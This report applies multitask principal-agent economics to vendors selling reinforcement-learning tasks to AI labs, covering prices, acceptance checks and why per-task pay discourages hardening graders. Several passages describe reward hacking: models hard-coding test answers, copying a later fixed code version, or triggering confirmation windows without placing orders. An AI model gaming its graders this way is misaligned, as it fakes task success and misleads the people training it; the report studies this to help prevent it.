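# How paying for measurable output distorts the work of reinforcement learning environment vendors

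## What do AI labs buy from environment vendors, and on what terms?

Reinforcement learning environments are simulated work settings in which AI companies train language models by trial and error. The model receives a task, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet, and an automatic score of the result guides its further training. AI labs, the companies that develop the leading models, make some of these environments themselves and buy more from outside vendors. A lab can easily count what a vendor delivers and check that it runs, but it is much harder to tell whether the score rewards the right behavior. Economists have a well-developed theory of what happens when a buyer pays for the part of a job it can see and hopes the rest will be done too.

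### One task, from prompt to reward

In an invented but typical example, a function in an open-source calendar library miscounts the days between two dates whenever 29 February falls between them. A vendor copies the version of the library from before its developers fixed the bug and puts it in a container, a sealed package of software that behaves like a small separate computer. Inside, the model can read files, edit them and run commands. The container and these permitted actions make up the *environment*. The vendor then writes a prompt that describes the bug and asks the model to fix it.

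The model looks through the files, runs the function on a few dates, changes some lines and stops. Then the *grader* runs, which in this example is a script with two groups of tests. The first group failed on the faulty code and must now pass. The second group already passed and must still pass, so that the model isn't rewarded for a fix that breaks another function. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

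A model learns very little from one score, so the lab runs the same task many times, say 64. The training algorithm compares the attempts and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts. Barber and Denain, who studied the trade for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, point out that with such an algorithm, the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score.

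A *task* is one prompt together with its grader, set in an environment. Some people use "environment" to mean all three together. A simulated spreadsheet program can host hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. When no test can determine how good an attempt is, as with a slide deck or a legal memo, a second model may score it against a rubric, a list of criteria that a human expert usually writes. Many papers call any grader a verifier.

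The *pass rate* is the share of a model's attempts that the grader marks as successful. It depends on the model as much as on the task, and rewording a task can change it a lot. For example, the data firm Turing built a simulated calendar system in which a model has to schedule meetings. The pass rate was roughly 90% when the tasks named each calendar by its identifier and roughly 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026).

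Suppose that instead of repairing the leap-year function, the model adds a line that recognizes the dates in the tests and returns the expected answers. The grader awards a 1, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the trick. Earning a high reward without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*. A researcher told Barber and Denain about models that look up a later version of the same code, which already contains the fix. *RL Environments are Worthless*, an essay by the vendor Chakra Labs, describes a simulated food-delivery site. If the grader checks only that a confirmation window appeared, the model may learn to click whatever opens such a window, without placing a valid order. A task is *hackable* if its grader allows reward hacking.

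*Reward integrity* is the degree to which a task gives high reward whenever the intended work is done, and only then. A task therefore also loses reward integrity when it rejects good work. For example, if the calendar tests required a helper function with a name that the prompt never mentioned, a good repair would score 0, and the model would learn to avoid it.

### Who sells tasks

Specialist startups provide part of the supply. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Some have since become substantial businesses with few staff. Halluminate, which sells finance environments, had nine people in October 2026, put its annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures, and counts four leading US labs among its customers, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises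 $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). Bespoke Labs, which builds simulated companies with code, support tickets and email, has raised $40 million, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). AfterQuery, with about 30 staff, sells environments, expert-written data and model evaluations. *两个00后给英伟达供数据，估值215亿* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a Forbes story, gives its valuation as $3.2 billion, up from $300 million five months earlier.

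The other large group is data firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labeled examples. Their strength is that they can put hundreds of lawyers or programmers on a project faster than a lab could hire them. The two groups are becoming harder to tell apart. In July 2026, Mercor bought the environment startup Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). In November, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new funding at a $20 billion valuation in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

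The labs buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer and on exclusive contracts, partly so that competition among them pushes prices down. They think OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and is building an in-house team to avoid paying vendors' margins. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams have driven purchases. These are analysts' judgments, which the labs have not confirmed.

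### Prices and quantities

The Epoch AI study is still the main source on prices. Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, all from environment startups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (younger companies that train their own models). The interviewees are few and anonymous, and most of those quoted on prices are founders of vendor firms, though a researcher on the buying side confirmed the central range.

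Labs usually pay $200 to $2,000 per task, and in rare cases $20,000 for especially complex software engineering. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One founder spoke of seven figures or more, and a neolab researcher had seen $300,000 to $500,000. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal, under which the vendor may not sell the same material to another lab, costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Environments can also be priced separately. Kourabi and Patel put a simple copy of a website at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a product like Slack. Chakra Labs nevertheless insists that "labs are not buying environments, they are buying tasks", which mostly matches how vendors quote their prices.

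Later in 2026 Foody gave a wider range on the record, saying in the Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that Mercor's tasks cost from $50 to $10,000. He mentioned a customer paying $2,000 per task for legal work and said certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. That price and that volume probably don't belong to the same order, because together they would come to $100 million a month. 董, relaying press figures in *英伟达拟入股AI数据供应商Mercor，后者估值达200亿美元*, puts Mercor's gross revenue from all customers at $614 million for the first half of 2026, or about $102 million a month. Bulk orders are presumably priced toward the low end of the range.

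Chinese prices look similar. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $450) for one record of real user behavior, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete work process. Such records don't necessarily come with a grader, so they are at best loosely comparable to tasks.

Labs also pay for the computing needed to train on the tasks they buy. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 per task, which originated as a forecast by Mechanize, a vendor. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* starts from attempts of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) each, priced at $15 per million tokens, or $1.50 per attempt. With 64 attempts in each of five passes over the task, that comes to $480. Mechanize then expected attempts to become five times longer within a year, which raises the total to $2,400. The estimate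 deserves some caution because Mechanize sells expensive tasks and uses the number to argue that cheap ones are a false economy. Still, the order of magnitude suggests that a badly made $200 task can waste several times its price on computing.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the whole market's size. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year and would likely spend three to five times as much going into 2026, still well short of a billion. (Wing is an investor in Bespoke Labs.) Both reports may be right, since one describes budget talks and the other money spent. Company revenues don't show the market's size because they mix environments with other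 data. Buyers' totals have the same problem. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes figure of about $500 million a year that six Chinese labs spend with US data firms, and adds that no separate estimate for environments exists. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's entire core budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million, so the two totals can both be right only if they cover different goods.

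### What the buyer can see at delivery

When a batch of tasks arrives, the lab can count them and see whether they came on time. It can start each container to check whether the task runs. It can also have a model attempt each task and record the pass rate, which it needs anyway because a task the model always or never solves is of little use for training. By Mechanize's figures, 64 attempts cost about $96, less than half the price of a $200 task.

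Software can also test the grader to some extent. Kourabi and Patel describe how this is done for SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. The procedure runs each task's tests on the faulty code, where at least one must fail, and runs them again after applying the known correct fix. Every test that failed must then pass, and no other test may break. Together with earlier filters, this cut about 450,000 candidates to 21,336 tasks with almost no human labor. These checks show that a task's grader rejects the unfixed code and accepts one correct answer, but they don't test how it handles the thousands of other things a model might try.

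To check reward integrity, someone has to look at what the model did in its high-scoring attempts and judge whether it was the intended work. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that Mercor runs ten attempts per task, scores them, and has AI systems and human reviewers check that the scores match the goal. For a legal task, the reviewer may have to be a lawyer. Ten clean attempts by today's model are also weak evidence of how a model will behave over hundreds of training attempts, as it gets better at whatever earns reward. The lab can therefore easily check the count, the date, the pass rate and whether the container works, but checking reward integrity takes expert time and still leaves some uncertainty.

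### Which terms are on record

Contracts between labs and vendors are rarely public. The clearest published terms come from Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models and runs a public exchange for environments. It pays outside programmers by bounty, a fixed sum for a finished job. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) offers $100 to $500 for jobs open to anyone and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for harder jobs assigned by application. Under its contributor guidelines, a programmer earns a bounty "by successfully merging a PR", which means that Prime Intellect has accepted the code into its shared collection. The standard evaluation command must work without extra configuration, the code must pass an automatic style checker, and the contributor must attach sample outputs. The guidelines also warn against unchecked AI-written code and ask contributors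 to be ready to explain anything odd.

Most of these conditions concern things that a reviewer can check in minutes. The larger bounties are stricter, and require anyone who rebuilds an established benchmark to reproduce the scores that several models are known to get on it. A grader that scores differently from the original would fail this test, but a faithful copy of a flawed grader would pass. For jobs without a listed sum, Prime Intellect sets the bounty by a difficulty scale. The terms can also give very little detail. Prime Intellect's $200 listing *IF-RLVR/Bench* names the source code to adapt and rates the job "Easy", but an applicant had to ask in the comments what exactly to deliver.

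Bounties of this size for open code are a poor guide to a seven-figure contract with a frontier lab. What they do document is a *piece rate*, payment per unit delivered or accepted, that depends on an *acceptance check*, a test the buyer runs before paying. For the labs the evidence is patchier:

| Term | What is known for AI labs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of payment | Price per task is "the most common"; ready-made datasets and hourly expert work also exist | On record, from one large seller (Sequoia Capital) |
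| Price and contract size | $200–$2,000 per task; six to seven figures a quarter | Anonymous interviews (Barber and Denain) |
| Exclusivity | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two anonymous founders (Barber and Denain) |
| Technical format | Anthropic requires specific sandbox frameworks in most domains | Analysts' belief (Kourabi and Patel) |
| Payment only after acceptance | Likely, given per-task prices | Inference |
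| Content of the acceptance check | Probably that the task runs and has a useful pass rate; how much grader review is unknown | Inference |
| Defects that surface after payment | Chinese buyers drop vendors whose data does not improve their models; no refund terms are public | Press report (虎嗅网) |

The argument about distorted effort depends most on the inferred rows. A per-task price does much less harm if labs inspect graders closely before they pay, or recover money when a task turns out to be hackable.

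### Principal, agent and moral hazard

Economists analyze such dealings with two roles. The *principal* wants a job done and pays for it. The *agent* does the job, bears the cost of the effort and knows more than the principal about how well it went. Here the lab is the principal and the vendor is the agent. (In writing on AI, "agent" usually means a model that acts on its own. The economists' term is older and has nothing to do with software.)

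*Moral hazard* arises when an agent's care affects the result but the principal cannot observe that care, and so cannot make pay depend on it. The agent then has a reason to take less care, at the principal's expense. In the textbook case of fire insurance, an owner with full cover has less reason to check the wiring. Moral hazard doesn't require fraud, since the agent may simply choose to spend time on other things.

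On Foody's figures, a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs the vendor $1,500. If it sells for $2,000, the vendor keeps $500. Spending three more hours trying to cheat the grader and closing any gaps found would cost $450, nearly the whole margin, and the lab might not notice the difference at delivery. But the vendor also wants the next contract, which gives a startup with two customers a strong motive to do the extra work, provided the customer eventually finds out which tasks were bad.

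Mercor has the same problem with its contractors that labs have with vendors. It pays them about 60 to 70% of its gross revenue, by 董's account, and has to judge from a finished rubric how carefully the contractor thought about the ways a model could cheat it.

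## What does multitask agency theory say?

The textbook remedy for moral hazard is to pay for results. A salesperson on commission has a reason to work hard even when nobody is watching. Paying for results is riskier when a job also has parts whose results the principal can't see, because the agent then gains by moving effort from those parts to the ones that pay, a shift called *multitask distortion*.

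Holmström and Milgrom gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They wanted to explain why so many employees get a fixed wage when their employers could tie pay to some measure of output. One of their examples was the dispute over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The usual economic models had only one kind of effort, so they could represent only the supporters' argument.

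### The model

An agent chooses an effort vector, t = (t₁, t₂, …), which lists how much effort to put into each of several activities. For a teacher, t₁ could be work on basic skills and t₂ work on independent thinking. The agent's cost, C(t), includes tiredness and lost time as well as money, and the principal's benefit is B(t). Each further unit of effort adds more to C and less to B than the unit before it. The principal may never observe B. For example, a school can't see what its students' independent thinking is worth twenty years later.

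The principal does observe some signals, x, which depend on effort and on chance. In the simplest version a signal is the effort itself plus random noise, x₁ = t₁ + ε₁. A class's test score, for example, reflects the teaching but also which students slept badly. Pay is linear in the signals:

pay = β + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

Here β is a fixed fee and each a is a pay rate, or *incentive strength*, which is the amount pay changes when measured performance changes by one unit. Under a pure fixed fee, every rate is zero.

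Noise in the signal makes the agent's income uncertain, and a higher rate increases that uncertainty. The number r measures how much the agent dislikes it. With normally distributed noise of variance s² and a standard form of risk aversion, bearing the risk of one signal costs the agent ½ra²s², so doubling the rate a quadruples this cost. The principal is indifferent to risk but must compensate the agent for bearing it, since otherwise the agent would turn the job down.

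The agent raises each effort until the last unit costs exactly as much as it earns. If Cᵢ is the marginal cost of activity i, meaning the cost of one more unit of it, then

aᵢ = Cᵢ(t) for every activity i that the agent undertakes.

Knowing this, the principal picks the rates that maximize the joint surplus, which with one signal is

B(t) − C(t) − ½ra²s².

The fixed fee β no longer appears because it only moves money between the two sides. The rates determine how much there is to share.

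With a single activity, the best rate is a = B₁/(1 + rs²C₁₁), where B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of effort and C₁₁ is how fast the agent's marginal cost rises. If B₁ is 10 and both C₁₁ and rs² are 1, the rate is 5, compared with 10 if there were no noise. The principal pays only half of what the extra effort is worth because a higher rate would put too much risk on the agent.

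### When only one activity has a measure

Suppose the school can measure basic skills but has no measure at all of independent thinking. It can set a₁ as it likes, while a₂ is necessarily zero. As long as the teacher still does some of both, the best rate is

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rs²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured effort, and C₂₂ is how fast its marginal cost rises. The decisive term is C₁₂, the amount by which one more unit of either activity raises the marginal cost of the other. When C₁₂ is positive, the activities are substitutes, usually because they draw on the same hours. When it is negative, they are complements, as when preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier to give. When it is zero, neither activity affects the other's marginal cost.

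If the school raises a₁ just enough to get one more unit of t₁, the marginal cost of the unmeasured activity rises by C₁₂. The teacher earns nothing from that activity, so the teacher cuts it by C₁₂/C₂₂, which brings its marginal cost back to zero. The school gains B₁ from the extra unit and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the cut, and the difference is the numerator of the formula.

The extra unit of t₁ costs the teacher a₁, because the pay rate equals marginal cost. The small cut in t₂ saves nothing, because its marginal cost was zero. To induce the extra unit of t₁, the rate has to rise by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂. The second term is subtracted because doing less of t₂ makes t₁ easier. The higher rate adds rs²a₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) to the cost of risk. At the best rate, the gain equals the sum of the two costs, and solving for a₁ gives the formula.

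The table keeps B₁ at 10 and sets C₁₁, C₂₂ and rs² to 1.

| Relation between the activities | C₁₂ | B₂ | Top of fraction | Bottom of fraction | Best rate a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | −0.5 | 8 | 14 | 1.75 | 8.00 |
| Independent | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 5.00 |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 1.75 | 3.43 |
| Close substitutes | 0.9 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.19 | 2.35 |
| Close substitutes, unmeasured work worth more | 0.9 | 12 | −0.8 | 1.19 | −0.67 |

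The measured activity is equally valuable and equally noisy in every row, but the best rate to pay for it falls by more than half between independent activities and close substitutes. The rate falls only because paying for the measured activity draws the agent away from other work.

Measuring the measured part more accurately hardly helps. If the noise in the row with the 2.35 rate disappeared, the rate would rise only to 2.8, far below the 10 that an extra unit is worth. The rate would also be 2.8 if the agent were a firm that doesn't mind risk, since r and s² enter the formula only as a product. A lab can count an environment vendor's delivered tasks almost perfectly, and a well-funded vendor may care little about risk, but neither fact makes a high piece rate safe. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström drew the general lesson that an employer may do best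 to attach no incentive to an activity, even one it can measure perfectly.

In the last row the best rate is negative, which would mean fining the teacher for good test results. But a teacher can easily lower test results, so a fine would mostly produce worse scores. When the agent can lower the measured result without effort, the sensible rate is zero.

In this theory, whether two activities are substitutes depends only on the agent's costs. Even if a lab needs both quantity and quality, because a task with a bad grader is worthless to it, the two still compete for the vendor's hours.

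*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the same reasoning to reward design for AI systems. A designer of self-driving cars can reward speed precisely but cooperative driving only unreliably. The designer may then have to reward speed less than would otherwise be ideal, so that the weaker reward for cooperation still affects how the car drives.

### The home contractor

Holmström and Milgrom also worked out an extreme case, in which the best contract has no incentive pay at all. A homeowner hires a contractor for a renovation. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, which I will group together as care. Three assumptions define the case:

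- Care is essential. A job done with no care at all is worth nothing, however quickly it is finished.
- Effort shifts freely. An hour costs the contractor the same whether it goes into care or speed, so the cost C depends only on total hours.
- The contractor does some work without incentive pay. Up to a certain number of hours, T, another hour costs the contractor nothing or is even pleasant. Beyond T, each hour is a burden.

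Proposition 1 states that the best linear contract is then a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. The proof compares the three possible kinds of bonus.

With no bonus, the contractor works T hours and doesn't mind how those hours are split between care and speed. The homeowner can therefore ask for the most valuable split. The surplus is the benefit from that split minus C(T), and nobody bears any risk.

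A positive bonus pays for hours spent on speed but not for hours spent on care. Both cost the contractor the same, so the contractor puts every hour into speed. The job is then worth nothing, but the contractor's cost and the cost of any risk remain. Since C is lowest at T hours, this is worse than the fixed fee.

With a negative bonus, the contractor spends no time on speed and at most T hours on care. Under a fixed fee, the homeowner could ask for the same division of hours, or a better one, without exposing the contractor to risk. So the fixed fee is the best choice in all cases. The argument against the positive bonus doesn't depend on risk aversion, so the result also holds for a risk-neutral firm.

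The result is extreme because it rests on extreme assumptions, under which a bonus of one cent a day would make the contractor abandon care completely. Real contractors presumably shift only some of their effort, and a hasty renovation is usually worth something. The formula with C₁₂ between 0 and 1 fits them better, and it gives a reduced rate instead of none.

Holmström and Milgrom used the proposition to explain why commercial construction contracts often reward finishing on time but home renovation contracts seldom do, even though renovation delays are common and very disruptive. Commercial work is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check its quality, and a bonus for speed does less damage. They conceded that another explanation is plausible, since homeowners often change the design midway, which would void any clause about the finishing date.

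A rough measure of quality makes some incentive pay possible. Holmström showed that if the agent can shift effort freely between two activities and the principal wants both, they must be paid at the same rate, because otherwise the agent drops the one that pays less. Both rates must be low, since a strong incentive on a noisy measure of quality exposes the agent to a lot of risk. The worse the quality measure, the lower the rate on the perfectly measured activity, which reaches zero when there is no quality measure at all.

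### Work that earns nothing extra

All of this depends on the agent doing some unmeasured work without incentive pay. The fixed fee has to be high enough for the agent to accept the job, but it doesn't change if the agent skips the unmeasured work, so the agent needs some other motive to do it. Most earlier theory left out such motives, which was harmless when the agent had only one activity. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that these motives can matter a great deal when there are several.

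As a numerical example, take the table's third row, where C₁₂ is 0.5, and let the benefit be 10t₁ + 8t₂. Suppose the agent likes the unmeasured work enough to do 4 units of it if there were nothing else to do. The cost function is then ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 4t₂. At a rate of 5, the agent supplies 4 units of measured effort and 2 of unmeasured effort, and the joint surplus is 37.5. Cutting the rate to 3.43 changes the efforts to about 1.9 and 3.0 and raises the surplus to 40.4. Under a pure fixed fee, the agent supplies no measured effort and 4 units of unmeasured effort, and the surplus is 40.0, nearly as high as at the 3.43 rate.

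Without the last term of the cost function, which represents the agent's liking for unmeasured work, the agent does none of that work at any positive rate. Cutting the rate from 5 to 3.43 then only reduces measured output, and the surplus falls from 25 to 22.5. The best rate is 5 again, as if the unmeasured activity didn't exist. Weaker incentives protect hidden quality only if the agent has some reason to supply it.

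If the home contractor, by contrast, finds every hour of work a burden from the start, a fixed fee produces no work, and a bonus for speed produces a fast, careless job. A careless job is worthless, so no contract based on speed alone can make the renovation worth doing. The homeowner needs either a way to measure care or a contractor who will take care without being paid extra for it.

This motivation can come from enjoyment, professional pride or the hope of future business. Holmström noted that the wish to impress future employers can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary. But he warned that it can skew effort just as much as a bonus, since people try to impress through whatever is most visible.

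Fairness may also motivate work that a contract can't specify. *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-task Principal-Agent Model* (2004) reports a laboratory experiment with two tasks, only one of which could be written into a contract. Almost all agents on a piece rate neglected the task outside the contract. When principals could instead pay a voluntary bonus afterwards, many rewarded high effort on both tasks, and agents worked hard on both because they expected this. But the principals had to see the effort to reward it, and a lab often can't see the effort a vendor puts into graders.

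Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build the same kind of motivation into a model where the agent is an AI system. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the system follows its evaluation instead of its designer's goals. A quality that the evaluation doesn't measure gets only 1 − λ times the weight the designer gives it, or a fifth of that weight when λ = 0.8. Because total effort is limited, the system puts too little into such qualities. The parallel with vendors is close, but the paper is about a lab training a model and does not include a firm that sells the evaluation.

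### Who owns the lasting value

Independent contractors often work under strong incentives despite the risks, which Holmström and Milgrom explained by who owns the assets. In their Proposition 2, an agent divides time between producing output and raising the value of an asset, such as a machine or customers' goodwill. The principal can measure the output, but nobody can measure the asset's value. Any change in that value goes to the asset's owner, which is the firm if the agent is an employee and the agent if they are a contractor. The proposition assumes that dividing the T hours the agent is willing to work well between both activities yields at least as much surplus as the best result from either activity alone.

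Under that assumption, an employee should always get a fixed wage. Any payment for output, however small, would draw all of the employee's time away from the asset, as the bonus did with the home contractor. A contractor is instead biased toward looking after the asset, because the contractor keeps the gains from doing so. The principal has to pay for output to keep it from suffering, so whenever contracting is the better arrangement, it comes with strong incentives.

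The better arrangement depends on risk. With no noise in either output or asset value, a contractor who receives the full value of the output makes the ideal choices. As noise or risk aversion increases, employment becomes more attractive, because an employee on a fixed wage bears no risk. Fast-food chains fit the pattern, since franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay.

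Holmström and Milgrom argued that incentive problems remain even without risk aversion when the two sides can't observe the benefit of the work well enough to transfer it. If they can, a large contracting firm that isn't risk-averse could avoid the trade-off by taking over the whole benefit and bearing the consequences.

An environment vendor is legally a contractor, but its position may resemble neither the contractor's nor the employee's in Proposition 2. If it sells tasks outright at a piece rate, it has a strong incentive to produce output, while most of the lasting gain or loss from a grader's quality goes to the lab. Proposition 2 rules out this combination of strong pay for output and no ownership of the lasting value. The vendor does own its reputation, however, and the more closely that reputation follows the true quality of its graders, the more the vendor resembles the contractor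 for whom strong incentives work.

### Dividing the work between people

A principal who can't measure one part of a job can also give that part to someone else. Holmström and Milgrom analyzed a principal who divides many small tasks between two identical agents, and found that no task should be shared. If two agents were responsible for the same task, both would bear the risk of its noisy measure, and the principal would have to compensate both for that risk.

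Holmström and Milgrom also found that when work is split between two agents, one should get all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all the tasks that are hard to measure. The first agent can then work under strong incentives, since they have no hard-to-measure work to neglect. The other gets weak incentives and a lighter load. This holds even when the two agents are equally able, because the split keeps the two kinds of work from competing for one person's time. Holmström suggested that schools could apply this by having specialist teachers for social and other soft skills and not holding them responsible for test results.

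The result assumes that the principal can separate tasks at will, which the two economists acknowledged is unrealistic. A factory worker who makes a part also determines how well it is made, and can always work faster by taking less care. Environment work is partly separable. A lab can pay one firm to write graders and another to attack them, but it can't separate the care that goes into writing a grader from the writing itself.

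Other assumptions can reverse the advice to separate tasks. In the model in *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2014), a principal facing moral hazard prefers to give substitute tasks to one agent instead of splitting them between specialists. So the case for separating tasks is weaker than the case for caution with piece rates.

When tasks can't be separated, the principal can restrict what else the agent does. Forbidding competing activities leaves the agent more time for the main job and requires no measurement. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the harder performance is to measure, the weaker the pay incentive should be and the more outside activities the principal should forbid. They saw this as a reason bureaucracies have rigid rules. By the same logic, an employer can let a salesperson on high commission decide how to spend their time.

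### Linear pay and short periods

The theory considers only linear pay, in which each extra unit of measured output earns the same amount. Many real contracts have thresholds, such as a bonus for reaching a monthly quota. Holmström defended linear pay with the example of a salesperson who, near the end of the month, has either met the quota or has no hope of meeting it. That salesperson gains by delaying sales until the next month. Linear pay removes this incentive because a sale earns the same whenever it happens.

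Holmström and Milgrom had earlier proved a stronger version of this. In their model, the agent adjusts effort continuously while watching the results come in, and the best contract pays a linear function of the final total. The simple model, in which the agent chooses effort once and pay is assumed to be linear, has the same solution. The proof requires particular forms of risk aversion and noise.

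*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. A principal who knows the average result of each level of effort, but not how widely results vary around it, gets the best guaranteed outcome from a linear contract, even with several tasks. In the basic version, each activity has a signal that is correct on average, and the agent dislikes all work from the start. The theorem therefore supports linear pay in general but doesn't directly cover the home contractor, who has an unmeasured activity and is willing to do some of it anyway.

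The linear form is a reasonable approximation of vendor pay. A lab may accept or reject each task outright, but if it pays the same price for every accepted task, total pay is linear in the number accepted.

The model's time horizon is a bigger problem. Holmström and Milgrom thought their model was best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, for work where results build up through steady effort. They admitted using it beyond those limits because it was so easy to work with. Labs' contracts often run by the quarter, which fits the model. But a lab may discover only months later that a grader was hackable, and the basic model doesn't include the later discovery of hidden quality or the vendor's risk of losing the next contract.

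## What does the theory predict for a vendor paid per accepted task?

A vendor paid a set price per accepted task is in much the same position as a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Its income depends on how many tasks it delivers, whether they arrive on time and whether they pass the lab's acceptance check. Anything the lab can't see at delivery earns nothing extra, at least until the lab discovers a fault. Per-task prices are on record, but how vendors divide their time under them is mostly inferred from the theory.

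### The work that shows and the work that doesn't

Most of the work on a task leaves visible results, including the prompt, the container and a known correct solution that passes. Tuning the difficulty does too, because the lab can measure the pass rate. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A vendor can run a model on its tasks before delivery and reword the ones that fall below the minimum.

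The hidden work, *hardening* for short, begins with an engineer trying to earn the reward without doing the task. The engineer also reads models' high-scoring attempts, then fixes the tests that accepted a shortcut. Each fix can create a new loophole or make the grader reject good work, so the engineer has to repeat these steps. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations to check against reward hacking".

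Reading ten attempts takes around 90 minutes, according to *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, a guide by Auriel W, a researcher who has worked on Google's Gemini models. At that pace, reading all 64 attempts from one round of training would take nearly ten hours. Auriel's checklist includes whether the model earned its score or reached the right answer by a shortcut, which the average score doesn't show.

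Hardening a grader competes with writing new tasks because both need the same people. To find a gap in a grader, an engineer has to understand the task about as well as its author and know how current models tend to cheat. An engineer who knows both is just as useful for writing the next task. In the theory's terms, the two activities are substitutes, and for a startup with a dozen engineers they are probably close to perfect substitutes. A large data firm can hire separate reviewers, but it still has to pay them.

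Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that piece rates were relatively rare in manufacturing, and that factories using them often also monitored quality carefully. If labs behaved like those factories, they would inspect graders closely when paying per task. The contracts are secret, so it isn't publicly known whether labs do this.

### A vendor with 1,000 hours

The rates in this example are assumed. A vendor has 1,000 hours of engineering time and earns $1,000 per accepted task. Making a task takes 10 hours, and the lab accepts 90% of tasks whether or not the vendor has hardened them. Without hardening, 30% of the accepted tasks are hackable. Hardening takes another 5 hours per task and cuts that share to 3%. At Auriel's pace, 5 hours is enough to read ten attempts, spend two hours on repairs and read ten more.

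| | No hardening | 5 hours of hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per task | 10 | 15 |
| Tasks made | 100 | 66.7 |
| Tasks accepted | 90 | 60 |
| Hackable tasks among them | 27 | 1.8 |
| Sound tasks among them | 63 | 58.2 |
| Vendor's income | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Buyer's cost per sound task | $1,429 | $1,031 |

Hardening costs the vendor a third of its income, and even one hour of it per task would cut income by about $8,200. The most profitable amount is therefore zero, as it was for the home contractor with a bonus for speed. An expected loss of about $1,200 per hackable task, through refunds or lost orders, would cancel the gain from skipping hardening.

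If the vendor hardens its tasks, the buyer gets 4.8 fewer sound tasks and 25.2 fewer hackable ones. The vendor works 1,000 hours either way, and the price only moves money between the two firms. The vendor's choice not to harden therefore makes the two firms worse off in total if the harm from one hackable task exceeds 4.8/25.2, or about a fifth, of a sound task's value. The buyer also pays $30,000 less for the hardened batch, so it would prefer that batch even if hackable tasks were harmless, unless a sound task was worth more than $6,250 to it.

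The harm from a hackable task could well exceed a fifth of a sound task's value. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task over the task's lifetime. If the model cheats throughout, the lab loses that money, and this loss alone passes the threshold unless a sound task is worth more than $12,600 after computing costs. A bad task can also spoil a whole training run by teaching the model the wrong things, and Auriel complains in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments* that the researcher then has to throw the vendor's material away. But a hackable task does no such harm if the model never finds the loophole, and a lab that notices the cheating early loses only part of the $2,400.

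A higher price doesn't change the vendor's choice. At $3,000 per task, hardening would cost the vendor $90,000 in lost income instead of $30,000. In August 2025, Mechanize noted that more tasks on a fixed budget mean less engineering on each. It expected labs to favor quality over quantity within about a year and to pay a few thousand dollars per task. Prices that Foody quoted in 2026 still started at $50, so any such shift has been partial. Labs that do pay thousands get better graders only if they also reject tasks with weak ones, or if the vendor fears losing such a valuable customer.

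The example also assumes that the vendor can sell every task that passes. If the lab ordered only 60, the vendor could make them without hardening in 667 hours, and the remaining 333 hours would be exactly enough to harden them all. If it had no other use for that time, it would lose no income by hardening them. At least one firm doesn't seem to have spare hours, since its founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited its revenue.

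### Fixed dates

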